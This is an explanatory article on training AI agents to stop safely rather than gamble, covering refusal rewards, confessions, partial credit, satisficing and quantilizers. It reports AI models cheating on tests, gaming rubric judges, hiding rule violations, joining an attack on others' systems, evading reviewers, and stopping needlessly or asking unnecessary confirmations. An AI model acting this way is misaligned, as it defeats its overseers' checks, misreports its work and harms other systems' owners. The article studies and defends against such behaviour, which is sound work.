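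The copies let training reinforce refusal even if the model never refuses on its own. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and six are wrong. CaRL adds six refusals, which brings the average reward of the 14 responses to −0.29, so each refusal scores above average. With five right and three wrong, the average is 0.18, so each refusal scores below average. Training therefore encourages refusal on problems that the model gets right less than half the time and discourages it on the others.

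The researchers trained two models, of 8 and 14 billion parameters, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured the "futile rate", the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of refusing. It fell from 65.5% to 7.0% for the smaller model and from 78.6% to 1.0% for the larger. Accuracy rose slightly for both, from 59.7% to 61.0% and from 63.3% to 67.3%.

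Without the copies, the same reward left the smaller model with a futile rate of 99%, and raising the reward for refusal to 0.5 made almost no difference. The larger model did better, at 23%. Guan and colleagues argue that refusals were too rare for the reward to work on its own. But in their table, the smaller model refused 14% of the time before training and the larger one only 8%, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

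The habit carried over only partly to Sudoku, which the models hadn't trained on. The futile rate fell from 89% to 43% for the smaller model and from 80% to 36% for the larger. The larger model's accuracy also fell by about 6 points. Fine-tuning on fixed examples of correct answers and refusals did much worse, with both models refusing over 90% of the puzzles and solving none.

CaRL doesn't teach a model why it failed. In one example, the trained model tried to make 151 from eight numbers, came no closer than 89, and apologised, saying that none of its approaches had worked and that further exploration would be unproductive. The report was honest about the attempt, but the puzzle has a solution, so a reader who took the report to mean that the task was impossible would have been wrong.

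Rewriting the last message is also less suitable for agents that take actions. If an agent deletes a shared database in a failed gamble, changing its last message to an apology leaves the deletion in the transcript, and training on that transcript would reinforce both. A developer would have to cut the transcript off before the first harmful step and put the failure report there.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

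OpenAI says it gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The company then compared how often gpt-5-thinking and o3, an earlier reasoning model, misrepresented their reasoning or actions in their replies.

| Test | o3: deceptive replies | gpt-5-thinking: deceptive replies |
|---|---|---|
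| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The reductions are large, but o3 is a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new training. These tests also closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of questions that a model should decline, the share declined rose only from 44% to 53%.

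These tests don't count false stops either, and a later problem suggests that OpenAI should measure them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking adds "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" to its tests of deceptive behaviour because OpenAI had found the habit in GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI doesn't link the habit to rewards for admitting failure, but a grader that rewards requests for clarification could easily encourage it, since asking takes much less effort than doing the task.

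The graders OpenAI announced after the Hugging Face incident reward such requests and safe stops, and also assess how an agent completed a task. OpenAI said its next generation of models already incorporated many of its alignment advances, but did not specify which.

The next model, GPT-6 Astra, was released in September 2026 and did far better on a test that OpenAI based on the incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of public products, did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal, even when it could have evaded the reviewer and had no other way to finish the task. Sol had tried only 0.29% of the time, so this test left little room for improvement. OpenAI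 also lists a score of 100% for Astra on "Impossible ExploitGym" but doesn't define it.

It is unclear how much of this comes from rewarding safe exits, because OpenAI changed everything from the pre-training data to the grading. OpenAI also designed the main test around an incident whose causes it was working to remove, so the result may not extend to other kinds of impossible task. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, which makes it harder to check why Astra stayed within its limits.

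Anthropic's models have also faced impossible coding problems. *Section 4a*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% of the time, or 37.5% when discouraged. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because using a trick to pass a coding test is a much milder offence than attacking someone else's computers.

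### Paying for a confession afterwards

In December 2025, OpenAI described a way to reward a model for honesty after it has gambled. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, the model first answers as usual. A second prompt asks it to list its instructions and report whether it followed them. The grader scores this report only for honesty, and separately from the answer, so a model that cheated can still earn the full reward for admitting it.

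OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between exactly 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of the wrong length and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each, then admitted in its confession that the counts were wrong. Across the tests, the model broke a rule and hid it 4.4% of the time.

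If that rate is a share of all responses, the model may have concealed a larger share of its violations. For example, if it broke a rule in a fifth of its responses, it would have concealed 22% of its violations. Encouragingly, the model's confessions became more accurate during training, even as it got better at fooling a weak grader with its answers.

Rewarding confessions separately from the task makes them honest, but it also stops them from deterring gambles. In the example of the agent with the database, the shortcut is worth 0.40, honest work 0.02 and stopping 0. If an honest confession earns another 0.5, the three options are worth 0.90, 0.52 and 0.50. Their order and the gaps between them stay the same, so GRPO still reinforces the shortcut.

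If a developer tried to fix this by cutting the answer's reward whenever the model confesses, the model could learn to keep quiet. For example, if confessing to a cheat loses 1 from the answer's reward and earns 0.5 for honesty, the model does better to keep quiet unless it is likely to get caught. Confessions are more useful for identifying which training tasks encourage cheating, so that developers can fix them before the next run. The Decoder reports that OpenAI describes the method as a way to expose misconduct, not prevent it. A quick confession may still help someone repair the damage.

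### Paying extra for finding a flawed test

One untested proposal would give an agent a higher reward for reporting a way to cheat a test (say, 1.1) than for passing it, so that reporting is more attractive than cheating. To prove its claim, the agent would explain the flaw and submit two nearly identical answers that should both fail, one of which passes because it exploits the flaw. Several AI judges would check the report before a person confirmed it, and developers would then fix the test.

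For an agent that has already found a reliable cheat, the extra reward works only if the judges rarely reject true reports. Silent cheating gets a reward of 1, so a reward of 1.1 for an accepted report is better only if the judges accept more than 91% of true reports. If other checks catch a fifth of silent cheats, and those get no reward, the average reward for cheating falls to 0.8 and an acceptance rate above 73% is enough.

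Such a reward could lead agents to look for flaws instead of doing the task. Suppose an agent can search first and work afterwards, and finds a reportable flaw in 3% of tests. If its chance of honest success is 0.9, searching adds 0.03 × (1.1 − 0.9), or 0.006, to its expected reward. If its chance is only 0.02, searching adds about 0.03. A small penalty for searching would therefore stop the agent from looking for flaws in tasks it can do, but would be less effective in tasks where it is stuck. As developers repair the tests, searching adds less to the expected reward on all tasks.

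That reasoning doesn't hold under standard GRPO, which exaggerates small differences by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight attempts succeed honestly and get a reward of 1, and the eighth gets 1.1 for a report, the report scores +2.65 and each honest success scores −0.38. The scores would be the same if the reward for the report were 1.01 or 2. Training would thus push the model away from honest work on a task it had mastered. Adding a reward for the report to the task grade doesn't avoid this either, unless the agent also finishes the task properly. A developer could leave out the division, or score reports separately from the task.

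An agent could also create a flaw and then report it. If it can edit the test files, it can weaken a check and demonstrate the trick for a reward of 1.1, more than honest work could earn. The judges should try every reported trick on a copy of the environment saved before the agent started. This undoes the agent's changes to its own copy, but not its changes to a system that several agents share, such as the software package service that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board. Developers would have to restore shared systems as well, or one agent could plant a flaw for another to report.

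The proposal includes two more checks on false reports. Developers would include some tests that they have good reason to think secure, and an agent that reported flaws in them would lose reward or the right to report. After a rejected report, the agent would face the same task again without the option to report, and the judges would look for the trick it had described. Neither check removes the risk that practice at finding flaws makes a model better at exploiting them. A developer can limit that risk by rewarding the agent only for grader flaws it can demonstrate inside its own test environment, and giving no reward for reports that required unauthorized access.

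## Giving credit for unfinished work

An agent that reports failure usually gets the same reward whether it finished most of the task or none of it. With partial credit, it gets a higher reward if it finished most of the task.

Suppose a grader runs ten tests on a program. The agent's honest version is certain to pass six, and the agent sees no honest way to pass the other four. It has also found a shortcut that passes all ten with probability 0.3 and otherwise breaks the program, so that none pass. If the grader gives 1 for passing all ten tests and 0 otherwise, the honest version earns 0 and the shortcut averages 0.3. If the grader gives 0.1 for each test passed, the honest version earns 0.6 and the shortcut still averages 0.3, because it passes either all the tests or none.

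If passing no tests earns 0 and passing all ten earns 1, the shortcut has an expected reward of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, whatever the scale gives in between. Honest work is therefore better whenever six tests earn more than 0.3. An exit reward must also exceed 0.3, but partial credit grows as the agent works, and the agent can try for a seventh test without giving up credit for the first six. Partial credit should therefore cause fewer false stops. It does little to discourage the shortcut when the agent has achieved almost nothing. With two tests passed and credit proportional to tests passed, honest work earns only 0.2, so the shortcut is still better.

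If the agent can also keep a copy of its honest program and submit that when the shortcut fails, the shortcut is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. Honest work is then better only if the grader catches more than two in seven of the failed gambles and cancels their credit.

### The shape of the reward curve

Partial credit doesn't have to rise in a straight line. The table compares four curves for the same ten tests.

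| Reward | Six tests earn | Fewest tests at which honest work beats the shortcut | The tenth test adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the share passed (flattens near the top) | 0.77 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Share passed (straight line) | 0.60 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Square of the share passed (steepens near the top) | 0.36 | 6 | 0.19 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 10 | 1 |

A different gamble leaves the agent with either ten tests or two, with equal probability, so the average is still six. On the flattening curve, the four extra tests add less than the four lost tests take away, so the gamble averages 0.72 and the agent does better to keep its six. On the steepening curve, the extra tests add more, and the gamble averages 0.52, compared with 0.36 for keeping six. On a straight line, gambling and keeping six give the same average score. Flattening curves therefore discourage variable results, while steepening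 curves encourage them, most strongly in the extreme case of all-or-nothing grading.

Flattening weakens the incentive to finish, because the last tests add little reward. If the computation for each further test is worth 0.06 of reward, an agent that has passed six tests would finish all ten under the straight line but stop at seven under the square root. A bonus for passing everything would restore the incentive, but it would also make the gamble more attractive. If the bonus is half of the total reward and the other half is proportional to the share of tests passed, passing six earns exactly 0.3, so the bonus has to stay below half to deter the gamble.

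Standard GRPO is partly insensitive to the curve, just as it can be to the size of a penalty. If seven of eight attempts submit the six-test program and one takes the all-or-none shortcut, training favours the shortcut whenever it works more than half the time, whether six tests earn 0.77 or 0.36. A shortcut that works 55% of the time would become more common even under the straight line, where honest work earns the higher reward of 0.77.

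The argument so far is arithmetic, and the training experiments described below test it only indirectly. They measure how partial credit affects a model's ability, such as how fast it learns, how many problems it solves or how good its answers are, but not how often it takes a reckless action. A direct test would train two copies of a model on tasks with a planted shortcut, one copy with all-or-nothing rewards and the other with partial credit, and count how often each took the shortcut.

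### Credit per test

Tests are the easiest parts of a task to check separately. The grader must be able to run each test on its own, and the agent must not be able to edit the tests or read the ones that determine its reward. In *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026), for instance, the agent sees one failing public test after each attempt, but its reward is the share of hidden tests it passes.

Partial credit can give GRPO a difference in reward to learn from on hard problems where every attempt fails. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared partial credit with all-or-nothing reward on three models, holding everything else constant. With GRPO, their main model learned faster at first under partial credit, but the advantage disappeared by the end of training. In all four of their comparisons, the share of problems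 solved at least once in 16 attempts was about 2 percentage points lower with partial credit.

Two other experiments adjusted how credit was calculated. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave more weight to tests that the model rarely passes and added a reward for passing the whole set. *RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) squared the share of tests that a program passes before its first failure.

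| Experiment | Model | Problems | All or nothing | Plain partial credit | Adjusted partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | LiveCodeBench and LeetCode | 40.6% | 40.9% | 40.4% (harder tests weighted more) |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | LiveCodeBench and LeetCode | 46.4% | 44.2% | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Codeforces | 31.6% | 29.4% | 40.4% |
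| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-2507 | LiveCodeBench v5 | 64.2% | 68.2% | 70.4% |

Plain partial credit lowered accuracy in two of these comparisons, made almost no difference in one and helped in one. The setups differ in too many ways to say why. Fu and colleagues, for example, also trained their model to revise its own earlier attempts.

The adjustments that raised accuracy also make gambling more attractive. Under Fu and colleagues' squared reward, an agent that passes the first six tests earns 0.36, barely more than the shortcut, and one that passes five earns 0.25, which is less. Extra weight on hard tests can have the same effect. If each of the four unsolved tests counts four times as much as each of the six solved ones, an honest agent earns 6/22, or 0.27, which is also less than the shortcut. A designer who wants both accuracy and caution should recalculate the break-even point after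 every such adjustment.

### Credit per verified step

When a task has stages instead of tests, the grader has to confirm that each stage happened and had its intended effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) describes agents that write programs to load data, build a model, train it and run it. A separate copy of a small language model inserts print statements into the program, and the grader gives credit for each expected message that appears. This keeps the agent from reporting its own progress, but a message shows only that the program reached that line. Opening the saved file or running the trained model would be a stronger check.

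The size of the partial credit also matters. A program that fails completely gets −10, and each completed stage adds 0.1. If the additions start from −10, a program that completes four stages gets −9.6. That 0.4 difference is enough to rank failed attempts for learning, but an agent with a 30% chance of a positive score would still gamble.

Another method scores each step by how much it raises the chance of a correct final answer. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on maths problems by stopping each solution at five points and having the model finish it several times from each one. With equal numbers of training updates, the method beat ordinary GRPO by 1.5 percentage points. But the extra continuations made up 91% of the text the model generated. With the same amount of generated text, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates to the method's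 50 and ended 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time, ordinary GRPO was 7.8 points ahead.

Such scores are also a poor defence against gambling, even where a developer has the resources to compute them. Each step earns credit equal to the change in the estimated chance of success, so the credit for a whole attempt adds up to the final result minus the starting estimate. Honest work that ends in failure therefore gains nothing overall. A step towards a shortcut also earns credit if the shortcut usually gets past the grader.

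### Credit from a written rubric

For an essay or a piece of medical advice, a developer can write a list of criteria and have a language model judge which ones the answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The judge should be able to check each criterion against the answer itself or a source it has at hand, and some criteria should cover errors, so that a false statement lowers the reward.

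*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows what happens when the list is incomplete. A model trained on a rubric scored better than the original by that rubric, even with a strong judge, but worse when similar judges assessed overall quality without it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for mentioning particular things, so the model wrote longer answers with more claims. It could also earn safety credit by adding a standard line about consulting a doctor.

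### When partial credit rewards the wrong thing

The medical disclaimer earns credit for the form of an answer instead of its content, and programs can do the same. *Agnostics* (2025) describes an experiment that gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without an error but produced a wrong answer. The models learned to write programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed text such as "0". On held-out problems from the same source as the training data, two models trained this way solved 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for a model trained without the partial credit.

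Printing "0" earns 0.2 for certain. A real attempt earns 1 if it is right, 0.2 if it is wrong but runs, and 0 if it crashes. With a 5% chance of being right and a 25% chance of crashing, an attempt averages 0.19, so printing "0" scores higher. *Agnostics* reports that the average reward from partial credit rose faster in the training logs than the average reward from full solutions, which is a clear sign of this problem. The remedy is to give no reward for merely running and to subtract whatever a trivial program would score.

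*SecureCodeRL* (2026) goes further and gives 0.6 to any program that prints something, with the remaining 0.4 depending on the share of tests passed. In the ten-test example, honest work then earns 0.84, and the shortcut earns 0.72 if its failures still print something. The lead of honest work falls from 0.30 to 0.12 because failed gambles now receive credit too. A program that passes six tests earns only 0.24 more than one that just prints "0".

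Agents can also earn credit for the easy parts of a task without solving the hard part. Wang and colleagues found that for 53% of the problems in TACO, a large set of programming exercises, Qwen3-8B already passed more than 90% of the tests at least four times in five before training. An attempt can therefore score above average by passing a few more easy tests, without progress on the hard ones. In the logs, the average reward rises while the rate of full solutions stays flat. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model rewarded for getting close to a target text reached an average reward of about 0.6 without ever producing the exact text.

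One fix is to use partial credit only as a warm-up. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles that it had never solved in 128 attempts each. When they gave credit for each test passed, progress stalled after about 100 steps, and fewer than 0.01% of attempts passed every test. They then trained a warmed-up copy with an all-or-nothing reward. Its success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Li and colleagues found no clear benefit from a similar switch on ordinary coding problems, so the warm-up may matter most when a model starts with no successes. The switch also brings back the original incentive to gamble, so a developer should close any shortcuts first.

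Shortcuts can earn partial credit too. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a program used a brute-force method too slow to ever pass the largest tests, yet it passed 84% of all the tests and scored above a program with the right method and a small bug. Another AI model classified the model's failed attempts as either fixable or fundamentally wrong in approach. On 116 of the 318 tasks with both kinds of attempt, the best wrong approach passed more tests than the best fixable attempt. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, DeepCoder's developers rewarded only complete success, partly to stop the model from printing memorised answers to public tests. A developer who keeps partial credit can compare scores on visible and hidden tests. If only the visible scores rise, the agent is probably fitting its program to those tests, and only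 the hidden tests should earn credit.

For rubric-based grading, the equivalent check is a second judge. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regrades answers with a stronger model from another family and tracks how many criteria the training judge accepts but the stronger one rejects. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one judge is more lenient, but a widening gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. To counter this, the paper leaves out some criteria at random at each step. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge so that developers can test whether their monitoring detects when a model begins to exploit them. A stronger judge with the same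 rubric will still miss whatever the rubric leaves out, so developers should make some comparisons without the rubric.

### When half-finished is worse than not started

Suppose an agent has to move a shop's records from an old database to a new one, and gets stuck after six of ten tables. Orders are now in the new database and payments in the old one, so the shop may lose orders or charge customers twice. A reward of 0.6 for the six finished tables would teach the agent to leave the shop worse off than before. The score alone doesn't show whether the system works when the agent stops, so the logs need a separate check for that. The runs to look for are those with a middling score and a failed check.

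A designer can often divide such a task into parts so that the agent can safely stop after finishing any of them. If the shop can run with some customers in each database, the agent can move one customer's records completely before starting on the next. The grader then gives full credit for each completed move and none for a partial one.

If a task can't be divided into parts that are useful on their own, a half-completed migration should earn less than an untouched database. But without partial credit, a stuck agent again has nothing to lose by gambling, so it needs a reward for restoring the original state and reporting the failure. The grader can check the restoration by comparing the database with a backup made before the agent started. The designer should also reserve enough of the agent's budget for it to undo its work.

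## Setting a target that is good enough

Partial credit gives a stuck agent something to lose, but the agent may still take risks to get a full score because it earns more. Satisficing removes that incentive by giving no extra reward for scores above a set target. The economist Herbert Simon used the word in 1956 to describe what he thought people and animals do instead of optimising, which is to settle for an option that is good enough and stop looking for a better one. If an agent needs to pass eight tests out of ten and has passed eight, it gains nothing by trying a reckless shortcut to pass the last two.

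### How a fixed target causes gambling

Suppose an agent can either take 80 points for certain or gamble on a 10% chance of 100 points, getting nothing otherwise. If the grader gives a reward of 1 for reaching 100 points and 0 for anything less, the certain 80 earns no reward and the gamble earns 0.1 on average, so the agent gambles. If the target is 80, the certain option earns 1 and the gamble still averages 0.1, so the agent takes the 80. An agent that maximised its average points would also take the 80, because the gamble averages 10 points. A target that is too high can therefore make an agent more reckless than having no target.

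All-or-nothing grading sets a target of this kind. A comment on Stuart Armstrong's essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* points out that trying to exceed a fixed level is the same as maximising a reward that is 1 above that level and 0 below it. Such an agent is still a maximiser because it maximises its chance of reaching the target.

Lowering the target reduces the number of tasks on which the agent has a reason to gamble, but the agent may also stop sooner on the others. Suppose the agent's best honest result is spread evenly from 0 to 100 points across its tasks. With a target of 80, honest work falls short on 80% of tasks, and on those tasks any gamble that might reach 80 beats honest work. A target of 30 cuts this to 30% of tasks. But on the other 70%, the agent may stop at 30 points when it could have reached 65 on average.

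A comment on *When to use quantilization* describes the same pattern among teachers whose pay depends on whether their pupils' test scores pass a threshold. Good teachers expect to pass anyway, so they have little reason to teach to the test, while bad teachers do it to improve their chances. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points and teaching to the test adds 10 points. Teaching to the test then raises the chance of passing from 98% to nearly 100% for a teacher whose pupils would otherwise average 20 points above the threshold, and from 16% to 50% for one whose pupils would average 10 points below it. The comment assumes that good teachers also care somewhat about real learning, since otherwise even a small gain would tempt them.

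### Targets that follow what is achievable

One solution is to lower the target when it goes out of reach. SatisfIA, a project that includes Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that do this. Each agent receives a target, called an aspiration, and chooses its actions so that its average result equals the target. It revises the target after every step.

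*Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* explains the method with a robot that shops for apples. The robot can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport. Walking always gets it there before closing time, and public transport does so with probability 2/3. At the market, it can buy three or six apples. Before choosing, the robot works out the lowest and highest average number of apples that each choice allows.

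| Choice | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the target is 2.5 apples. The robot gives each option its own target, which is 2.5 if that lies within the option's range and otherwise the nearest end of the range. The targets are therefore 3 for walking, 2.5 for public transport and 0 for staying at home. The robot then picks one option with a target at or below 2.5 and another with a target at or above it, and randomises between them so that the average is 2.5. If it picks staying at home and walking, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples. If it picks staying at home and public transport, it always uses public transport, because that option's target is already 2.5.

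After the journey, the robot revises its target. The original target of 2.5 was a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so the new one is a quarter of the way along the remaining range. If the market is open, the range is 3 to 6 and the new target is 3.75, so the robot buys six apples with probability 1/4 and three otherwise. If the market has closed, the robot can't get any apples, so the target drops to 0. The average is still 2/3 × 3.75 + 1/3 × 0 = 2.5. The same calculation works for longer tasks, and the average matches the target if the robot correctly predicts the results of its actions and the target was achievable at the start.

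The drop to 0 removes the reason to gamble after bad luck, but it happens only because the robot's model contains no other way to get apples. Suppose the model also includes breaking into the closed market, which yields six apples half the time and none otherwise. The range after arriving late is then 0 to 3, and the range for public transport is 2 to 5. The target of 2.5 is a sixth of the way along the public transport range, so a robot that arrives late aims for the same point in its new range, 0.5 apples, and breaks in with probability 1/6. A robot that maximised its apples, or its chance of getting at least three, would break in every time. To prevent the remaining break-ins, the designer would have to exclude break-ins when calculating the ranges, or have the robot walk.

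A target for the average also allows very uneven results. The robot could meet its target of 2.5 by getting six apples with probability 5/12 and staying at home otherwise. *Aspiration based designs 2* warns that an agent using this method to restore the Earth's temperature might choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Even a modest target can make an agent gamble. If its only options are the certain 80 points and the 10% chance of 100, an agent that must average exactly 60 takes the gamble two times in seven, because it has no other way to bring the average down.

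In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) let the designer set a range instead of a single number. With a range of 60 to 80, the agent can take the certain 80 every time. The designer can also set limits on several quantities at once, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. These quantities can be probabilities, such as at least a 70% chance of finishing a task and at most a 0.1% chance of damaging a shared database. If no plan meets both conditions, the calculation shows this before the agent starts, and the agent can hand the task to a human.

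Usually many plans meet the conditions, and the agent can use other safety standards to choose among them. Dima and colleagues suggest keeping results consistent, staying close to how people usually do the task, and avoiding situations where a malfunction could cause great disorder. They advise against simply minimising a combined danger score, since any such score may leave something out. Their agent chooses partly at random, with safer actions more likely.

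Today's language-model agents can't use this method directly, because it needs a model of the world that predicts the results of each action. *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* also requires a fixed, hand-written decision procedure, which rules out a single neural network that chooses the actions itself. The project began with agents that learn by trial and error. Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, describes versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. Those attempts had problems caused more by the learning algorithms than by the targets, so the project turned to planning. Dima and colleagues later reported preliminary signs that learning can work when the agent controls only one quantity.

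A developer training a language model could still use part of this idea by basing each task's target on what audited, honest attempts have achieved. If those attempts usually pass six tests out of ten, an agent with a target of six has reason to gamble less often than one with a target of ten. However, this target would not adjust to bad luck during the task.

### Choosing from the best of ordinary behaviour

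A quantilizer limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor proposed the design while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work. The designer starts with a base distribution, which lists possible actions and how often each occurs in ordinary behaviour, for example among people in the same situation. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected reward, keeps the best fraction *q* of the distribution and picks from it at random.

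This limits the harm even if the designer can't tell which actions are harmful. Suppose action *a* has probability *D*(*a*) in the base distribution and causes harm *c*(*a*), which is never below 0. Within the best fraction, the quantilizer picks actions in proportion to how common they are, so their probabilities rise from *D*(*a*) to *D*(*a*)/*q*. All other actions drop to 0, apart from one that falls across the cutoff and gets a share in between. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so for the quantilizer's probabilities *Q*(*a*),

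Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*D*(*a*)/*q*)*c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

A quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of ordinary behaviour. If ordinary behaviour causes a disaster 0.1% of the time, a quantilizer causes one at most 1% of the time when *q* is 0.1, and at most 10% of the time when *q* is 0.01.

The risk reaches these limits when the disastrous actions also have the highest expected rewards. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common actions, and the highest-scoring one is disastrous. A maximiser always chooses it, while a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 picks at random from the top 100 and so chooses it 1% of the time.

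*When to use quantilization* explains why other ways of staying close to ordinary behaviour offer weaker protection. If the designer subtracts a penalty for unusual actions from the reward, the agent still picks the action with the highest total, which may be disastrous. Taylor proved that, for a given limit on how much likelier any action can become, no method gives a higher expected reward than quantilizing.

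A developer can get a similar limit from a language model by having it write *n* plans and carrying out the one that scores best. A plan can be used only if it is among the *n*, so its chance of being used is at most *n* times its chance of being written on a single try. With ten plans, a 0.1% risk becomes at most 1%, the same limit as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. The developer has to score the plans before the agent acts on any of them.

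*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies random choice to an agent that sees false rewards in some states of its environment. The agent visits every state, picks one at random whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If 50 states pass the threshold and one of them has a false reward, the agent picks that state 2% of the time. A maximiser would pick it every time if the false reward was the highest. But visiting every state is a poor plan for an agent that can do lasting damage, because it would have to overwrite the database once to see the reward for doing so.

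### When ordinary behaviour is not safe

The bound is useful only if harmful behaviour is rare in the base distribution. More than half of the agents on the message board in the Hugging Face incident joined the attack. A quantilizer based on the behaviour of such agents, with *q* at 0.1, could join every time and stay within its bound, because the bound allows ten times their rate, which is more than 100%. A developer would need to start from a model whose earlier training hadn't rewarded reckless shortcuts, or from records of careful human work.

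The average risk can also be low while the risk is high on tasks where honest work has stalled. Suppose that in ordinary behaviour an agent takes a reckless shortcut on 0.1% of all tasks, but only when it is stuck, which happens on 5% of tasks. Its rate when stuck is then 2%, and a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 could raise this to 20% while keeping the overall rate within the bound of 1%. The developer should therefore measure ordinary behaviour separately on tasks where the agent is stuck. Adding a safe exit to the ordinary behaviour helps only if the exit's reward is high enough to rank it in the best fraction, because the quantilizer drops everything below that.

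According to *When to use quantilization*, the method suits tasks in which actions may do unlimited harm, but only limited good, that the reward leaves out. If the hidden harm has a known limit, maximising may be the better choice. If both the hidden harm and the hidden good are unlimited, only copying ordinary behaviour exactly gives any guarantee, because a quantilizer might discard rare actions whose hidden benefits had been making up for the harm of others. The essay describes this last case as the more realistic one for a fully general, autonomous agent, while a quantilizer may suit a narrower task.

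### How the risk grows over many steps

An agent that quantilizes each step separately multiplies the risk at each step. The table shows the highest possible risk of disaster over a 100-step task if ordinary behaviour has a 0.1% chance of disaster at each step, regardless of what happened earlier.

| *q* | Risk per step | Risk over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary behaviour) | 0.1% | 9.5% |
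| 0.5 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 10% | Over 99.9% |

The risk of a disaster that takes several unusual steps can grow much faster. Suppose a break-in takes three steps, and ordinary behaviour includes each one 10% of the time, given the steps before it. The sequence then has a probability of 0.1%. If each step has the highest expected reward when the agent reaches it, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 takes all three every time, so the break-in becomes a thousand times as likely. MIRI's summary also says that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

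Quantilizing once over complete plans would limit the risk of this break-in to 1%. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of situations they must cover, and *Aspiration based designs 1* argues that this soon makes the method impractical in complex environments. A developer can sample complete plans from a language model without listing them all, but the agent will often need to replan when something unexpected happens, and each new choice from the best fraction multiplies the bound by 1/*q* again. The agent could follow ordinary behaviour for routine changes and quantilize only a few major decisions. With two such decisions at *q* = 0.5, the probability of any sequence rises at most fourfold.

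### Capping the reward

A capped reward rises with the result up to a set level and then stays flat. Unlike an all-or-nothing target, it gives credit for results below that level. Suppose an agent can keep a guaranteed result or take a gamble that yields 200 points half the time and nothing otherwise. The table shows what the agent does under three rewards.

| Certain result | Reward equals points | 1 for reaching 80, otherwise 0 | Points, capped at 80 |
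|---|---|---|---|
| 80 points | Gambles | Plays safe | Plays safe |
| 60 points | Gambles | Gambles | Plays safe |
| 30 points | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles |

Without a cap, the gamble is worth 100 points, so the agent takes it in every row. With the cap, a win counts as 80 points and the gamble is worth 40, which is less than a certain 60. The capped reward is one of the flattening curves that discourage variable results in unfinished work. The cap doesn't stop an agent with 30 points from gambling, because that agent needs an exit reward above 40 points to stop.

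The designer has to cap each result before taking the average. The discussion of Armstrong's essay illustrates this with an agent that wants nine paperclips and can take a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ of them. The gamble averages ten paperclips, so it gets the maximum score if the designer caps only the average at nine, even though it almost certainly produces nothing. If each result counts for at most nine, the gamble is worth almost nothing and the agent makes nine paperclips. Reinforcement learning usually rewards each attempt separately, so a developer can apply the cap in the grader.

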